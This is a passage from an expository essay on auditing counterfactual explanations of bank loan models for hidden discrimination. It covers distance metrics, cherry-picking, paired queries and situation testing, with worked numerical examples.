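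These arguments favour regulating disclosure before the distance formula itself. A regulator could let a bank choose its own distance for advice but require it to state the distance's purpose and main exchange rates, such as €4,000 of income for €1,000 of savings. The bank could also be required to report any different feature that appears under a second reasonable distance. Officials who compare cases need more uniformity, so the regulator could require one fixed set of scales for measuring how narrow a refusal was. Publishing the distance does reveal more about the model, since a reader who knows that a case is the nearest can infer that the bank would refuse every closer one, but a few such inferences reveal far less than the model's full formula would.

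The EU could introduce such requirements without amending the AI Act. Günther and colleagues report that the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are developing technical standards for high-risk systems. Once the EU publishes references to these standards in its Official Journal, a provider that follows them is presumed to comply with the Act. According to the amending regulation, copied in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), delays to these standards were one reason for the changes. The Commission must request further standards and issue guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15, which include the duties to deployers and overseers. The instruction to issue guidelines doesn't cover Article 86, for which BEUC wants separate guidelines. BEUC's proposals cover the purpose and timing of explanations but don't address how an organisation should choose the alternative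 case.

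## Auditing explanations for hidden discrimination

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race or sex, that the law restricts as a basis for decisions. An auditor who suspects that a bank's model relies on a protected attribute could start with the explanations the bank has already sent out. Wachter and colleagues warn that such explanations can prove this reliance but can't rule it out. In their law-school experiment, only the black students' explanations mentioned race, although the same network scored every student.

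An explanation that mentions race proves that the model treats some records differently because of race, since the search returns the nearest accepted record. Suppose that record has a higher income and a different race from the applicant's. Changing the race back while keeping the higher income would give a nearer record, so the model must refuse it, or the search would have returned it instead. These two records differ only in race but get different decisions.

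This reasoning holds for L1, L2 and any other distance that grows with each extra change. It fails for Mahalanobis distance, where the nearest counterfactual may change race only because race and income are correlated in the data, and for methods that copy a real customer's record. The auditor can check whether the model used race by restoring the original race in the changed record and submitting it. If the model now rejects the application, it used race. Wachter and colleagues add that even then the bank may not have broken the law, because it may have a justification.

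### A bank that favours one group

Suppose the bank in the running example adds 0.5 to the score of anyone in a favoured group:

score = 0.05 × income + 0.10 × savings + 0.5 × group

Amounts are in thousands of euros, and the group variable is 1 for members and 0 for everyone else. The applicant is outside the group, so her score is 0.5 short of the 2.4 she needs. Membership alone would have got her the loan, as would €10,000 more income or €5,000 more savings.

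Under L1, with spreads of €8,000 for income and €2,000 for savings, the income change has a distance of 1.25 and the savings change 2.5. If the software counts any change of category as 1, as DiCE does, switching group is the nearest change and appears in the explanation. If the software divides by the standard deviation, which is 0.4 when 80% of applicants are members, switching group has a distance of 1/0.4 = 2.5, and the income change appears instead. Both explanations are true, and group can be left out without anyone at the bank acting in bad faith or even thinking about how the software treats yes/no columns.

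With these figures, explanations under the standard-deviation rule will never mention the applicant's group. A yes/no feature has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so the distance for switching group is always at least 2. If only 5% of applicants are outside the favoured group, the distance rises to 4.6, so explanations under this rule are least likely to reveal discrimination against the smallest minorities.

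Recourse tools remove the evidence of discrimination altogether when they freeze attributes that people can't change. Freezing them makes sense for advice, because the applicant can't switch groups, but it also prevents the search from returning group membership, however heavily the model weighs it. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* warns that such an explanation may also convince people that they were refused because of things under their control. In this example, the applicant would try to earn another €10,000, which is exactly the extra income the model requires from people outside the group. A provider can avoid the problem by running the search twice, with protected attributes frozen for the applicant's advice and free to vary for the auditor.

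### When an unchanged attribute is evidence

With a linear classifier and L2 distance, a counterfactual that leaves an attribute unchanged shows that the model ignores it. Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) prove in *XAudit* that a single counterfactual can show whether such a classifier uses a given feature, provided that the answer is truthful and gives the nearest record. The changes are then proportional to the model's weights, so every feature with a nonzero weight changes.

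For the bank above, raw L2 gives €95 more income, €190 more savings and a group value of 0.95. The auditor can see immediately that group membership affects the decision, but the applicant can't use this explanation because a person is either in the group or not. If the search has to keep the group at 0 or 1, the guarantee no longer holds. Under L2 scaled by 8, 2 and 0.4, the nearest such record has €8,000 more income, €1,000 more savings and the same group.

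Sparsity therefore helps an applicant but hinders an auditor. L1 gives the applicant a short list of changes by leaving out features that the model uses, and the auditor needs to see those features.

### Detecting a selective explanation

In these examples, the bank reported whatever its search returned. It could instead get several results and report one that it prefers. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, define cherry-picking relative to the provider's own procedure, which consists of the models, the explanation methods and a rule for ranking the results and breaking ties. An explanation is cherry-picked if the procedure ranks another one above it.

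In their example, Bob refuses Alice a loan and tells her that €10,000 more income and two more years of work would have changed the decision. Identifying as male would also have changed it. Bob has said he prefers explanations with fewer changes, so by his own rule he should have given her the one about gender.

The definition of cherry-picking takes the ranking rule as given. A bank that divides by the standard deviation and reports the income change isn't cherry-picking, because income ranks first under its rule. An audit for cherry-picking would therefore clear the bank, even though its letter omits the same fact as Bob's.

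What an auditor can check depends on her access:

| Access | What the auditor has | What she can check |
|---|---|---|
| Full | The stated models, methods and ranking rule, with code and random seeds | Whether the stated procedure produces this explanation and ranks it first |
| Partial | Some of these, such as the code without the seeds | Whether the explanation is compatible with the parts she has |
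| Explanations only | The letters | Very little, unless they contradict one another or the bank's account of its model |

A random seed is the number that fixes a program's random choices, so without it she can't repeat a run exactly. Even with full access, she sees only what the provider discloses. A successful rerun shows that the stated procedure could have produced the letter, but not that the provider never tried anything else.

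Hinns and colleagues tested auditing with full access on the Adult census data, using a random forest and ten seeds for DiCE, which gave up to ten candidate explanations per person. The reported explanations avoided changes to sex, relationship and marital status, contrary to the stated ranking rule. Checking ten people exposed the departure when the stated rule was Euclidean distance. When it was the number of changed features, the same ten people showed no discrepancies and the first 100 showed eight. Counting features produces many ties, which leaves little for an auditor to test.

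She also needs a large enough sample. If 8% of cases reveal a discrepancy, a random sample of ten will contain none of them 43% of the time. She must check 36 cases to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

Average quality scores can't replace these checks. Hinns and colleagues compared runs in which DiCE could change any feature with runs in which it could change only non-sensitive ones. They paired the runs by seed and averaged each over 500 people. In 25 of the 100 pairs, the restricted run changed fewer features on average, even though forbidding some changes should make explanations longer. This version of DiCE stops at the first valid record it finds, so chance can affect the number of changes more than the restriction does. An exact search wouldn't have this problem, because removing options can never bring the nearest case closer.

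Hinns and colleagues prove that detection is impossible for an auditor who has only the explanations and can't rule out any model, method or ranking rule. Any explanation might then have ranked first under some procedure. Most auditors know more than that, however. If a bank says that its score is linear, for example, it can't consistently tell one applicant that more savings alone would have been enough for approval and another that less savings alone would have been. Finding two such letters shows that the bank's account is wrong. A single better-ranked explanation shows that a letter was cherry-picked, but proving that it wasn't is much harder because the auditor has to check every candidate.

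Explanations that look fair are also weak evidence that a model is fair. *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2021) shows that people can build models that pass audits based on counterfactuals while treating groups unequally. An auditor therefore needs a procedure that doesn't depend on the provider's explanations alone.

### Fixing the distance in advance

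The audit should begin before the provider has any results to choose from. Hinns and colleagues conclude that limiting the provider's choices beforehand works better than looking for cherry-picking afterwards, and they recommend safeguards for each party:

- Developers of explanation software should let users control every source of randomness.
- Providers should disclose the whole procedure, including settings, seeds and the search budget. They should state the budget as a number of model evaluations, because a time limit means different things on different computers.
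- Auditors should rerun the declared procedure and see how much the results change with other seeds and settings.
- Regulators should agree on standard procedures for each field, such as banking.

Where a search must be random, they suggest that a policy fix the seeds or require results from several seeds. A regulator could adopt most of this without deciding which distance is best for advice, because the audit requires only a commitment that the provider can't revise later.

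The auditor should also ask how the distance metric counts a change in each protected attribute, and convert the answer into money. In the loan example, counting a switch of group as 1 makes it equivalent to €8,000 of income, and dividing that 1 by 0.4 makes it equivalent to €20,000. In the bank's model, switching group has the same effect as €10,000 of income. The letter mentions group instead of income only when the metric's figure is below the model's, so the auditor can predict from these two figures that the letter will leave group out under the second rule.

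Fixing the distance in advance lets auditors detect later departures from it, but it can't establish that the distance was a good choice or that the model is fair.

### Querying the model directly

An auditor who can submit records to the model can test it without a distance metric, by submitting an applicant's record twice, changing only the group, and comparing the decisions. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that an examiner with this access should ignore the provider's explanations and investigate the decisions themselves, using tests and data she chooses. I think they are right if her goal is to find discrimination in the model, but the explanations still matter if she also wants to know whether applicants have been misled.

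If the two decisions differ, the protected attribute determined this applicant's result, even if one shares Kasirzadeh and Smart's doubts about supposing a different race. If the decisions are the same, the attribute may still have counted against her. For example, an applicant with an income of €24,000 and savings of €4,000 scores 1.6 outside the group and 2.1 inside it, so the bank refuses her both times. The auditor will see the 0.5 difference only if the model returns scores as well as decisions.

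The auditor can check the rest of the model by testing random pairs of records that differ only in the protected attribute. If decisions differ in a fraction ε of all such pairs, the chance that n random pairs show no difference is (1 − ε)ⁿ. When ε is 1%, that chance is about 5% for 300 pairs. If she finds no difference in 300 pairs, she can therefore be fairly confident that the attribute changes fewer than 1% of decisions among records like those she sampled, though it may still change a few.

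Truthful explanations can reduce the number of queries an audit needs. For one decision tree trained on the Adult data, Yadav and colleagues needed an average of 11 queries to detect that the tree used gender when they could see the path each record took through it, compared with 248 for random testing. They suggest going back to random pairs if the explanations turn out to be false. Querying won't help if the provider answers from a model other than the real one, so they also suggest that a trusted third party could hold the real model.

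Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, ran a paired test on a larger scale. The model used census records to predict whether people earned more than $50,000, and this prediction stood in for a decision to advance a job applicant. Its inputs included sex, race and whether the person was at least 40. Barach submitted each record unchanged, then again with all three attributes set to their supposedly favoured values. The decision changed for 8.0% of people.

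However, only 0.9% of people would have gained from the change, while the remaining 7.1% would have gone from accepted to refused. This is probably because the test treated people under 40 as the favoured age group, although older people tend to earn more in census data. An auditor can avoid this confusion by switching attributes one at a time as well as all together, and recording which way each decision changes.

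### Rerunning the search with protected attributes free

To find out what the letters left out, the auditor can repeat the provider's search using several distances and allowing every protected attribute to change. One of these distances should give almost no weight to switching a protected attribute. Under that distance, the nearest case will include the switch whenever it reduces the other changes needed.

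In the ordinary explanation, the applicant on €24,000 needs €16,000 more income. If switching group adds almost no distance, the nearest case changes her group and adds only €6,000. The €10,000 difference is the extra income the bank demands from her because she is outside the group. At her current income, the bank would refuse her in either group, so an auditor who can query the model but sees no scores would miss this difference by changing only her group. The search reveals it.

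Repeating the search for a sample of refused applicants shows how often the protected attribute mattered and how often the provider's distance kept it out of the letter. If the attribute appears under most reasonable distances but never in the letters, the provider should have to justify its choice of distance. The auditor should confirm each result by switching the attribute back and resubmitting the record. A heuristic search may miss a decision that depends on the attribute, so finding nothing doesn't prove that the model ignores it.

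### Comparing whole groups

None of these tests will find much if the model has no column for the protected attribute and relies on stand-ins such as a postcode. Popoola and Sheppard (2026) note in *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* that changing race but not postcode can also produce a combination that rarely occurs in the population. To detect discrimination through stand-ins, the auditor has to compare results between whole groups.

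In Barach's experiment, a large disparity remained after the direct effect of sex was removed. The model originally accepted women at 8% of the rate for men, while the usual American benchmark, the four-fifths rule, requires at least 80%. Replacing every decision that had changed in the paired test raised the figure only to 45%, because features such as education and working hours are correlated with sex. Much of that improvement must have come from refusing more people. The model had accepted 12.8% of applicants, and the correction withdrew more than half of those acceptances.

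Situation testing checks whether the bank treated similar people differently, which a gap in acceptance rates can't show by itself. The auditor takes one complainant and compares the decisions for similar people inside and outside her group. Suppose the bank refused 12 of the 15 women most like her and 5 of the 15 most similar men. The gap in refusal rates is 47 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 15 to 78, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Who counts as similar again depends on the distance metric, which the auditor should choose before looking at the decisions.

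*Counterfactual Situation Testing* (Alvarez and Ruggieri, 2025) changes which men count as similar to a woman. In its example, a bank looks only at salary and account balance and refuses a woman who earns 35,000 and has 7,048 in her account. The paper uses a causal model of how gender affects both figures to calculate that, as a man, she would have had 50,796 and 13,852. It then compares women like her with men whose figures are close to those. This method found more cases of possible discrimination than ordinary situation testing did.

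Ordinary situation testing shows whether the bank treated men and women with similar finances differently. The causal version also counts the disadvantage women face in the labour market, which the bank didn't create but its model passes on. Whether the bank is responsible for that disadvantage is a legal and moral question. The statistical result depends on a causal model that Alvarez and Ruggieri describe as an agreed view, not necessarily the correct one. They also found that testing for gender and race separately can miss discrimination against people disadvantaged by the combination.

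Auditors can also compare explanations across groups, and *On Explaining Unfairness* (2024) describes two ways to do so. One measures "burden", the average distance from each group's refused members to their counterfactuals. The other, PreCoF, compares how often each feature changes in each group's explanations. Burden depends on the distance function, and it can understate discrimination because it leaves out everyone the bank accepted.

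Suppose members of the favoured group have scores spread evenly from 1.4 to 3.4. The bank refuses half of them, and those it refuses are 0.5 short on average. People with the same finances but without the extra 0.5 have scores from 0.9 to 2.9, so the bank refuses 75% of them, with an average shortfall of 0.75. The averages differ by only 0.25, half the real penalty, because the penalty also pushes some people just below the threshold, and their small shortfalls lower the group's average. An auditor who compares burdens should therefore compare refusal rates too.

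Equal results don't prove equal treatment either. Popoola and Sheppard describe a lender that judges men mainly on their credit scores and women mainly on their employment history, and argue that American credit law forbids this even if approval rates are the same. To detect it, they match each person with the nearest member of the other group who has the same recorded outcome, as measured by Euclidean distance on financial features. They then compare how much each feature contributed to the two people's scores.

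A bank might score men with the original formula, 0.05 × income + 0.10 × savings, and women with 0.075 × income alone. A man with an income of €28,000 and savings of €12,000 scores 2.6 and gets the loan, while a woman with the same finances scores 2.1 and doesn't. With an income of €36,000 and savings of €4,000, the woman scores 2.7 and gets the loan, while the man scores 2.2 and doesn't. If these four kinds of applicant are equally common, the approval rates for men and women match exactly, and an auditor will find the difference only by submitting the same finances under both sexes.
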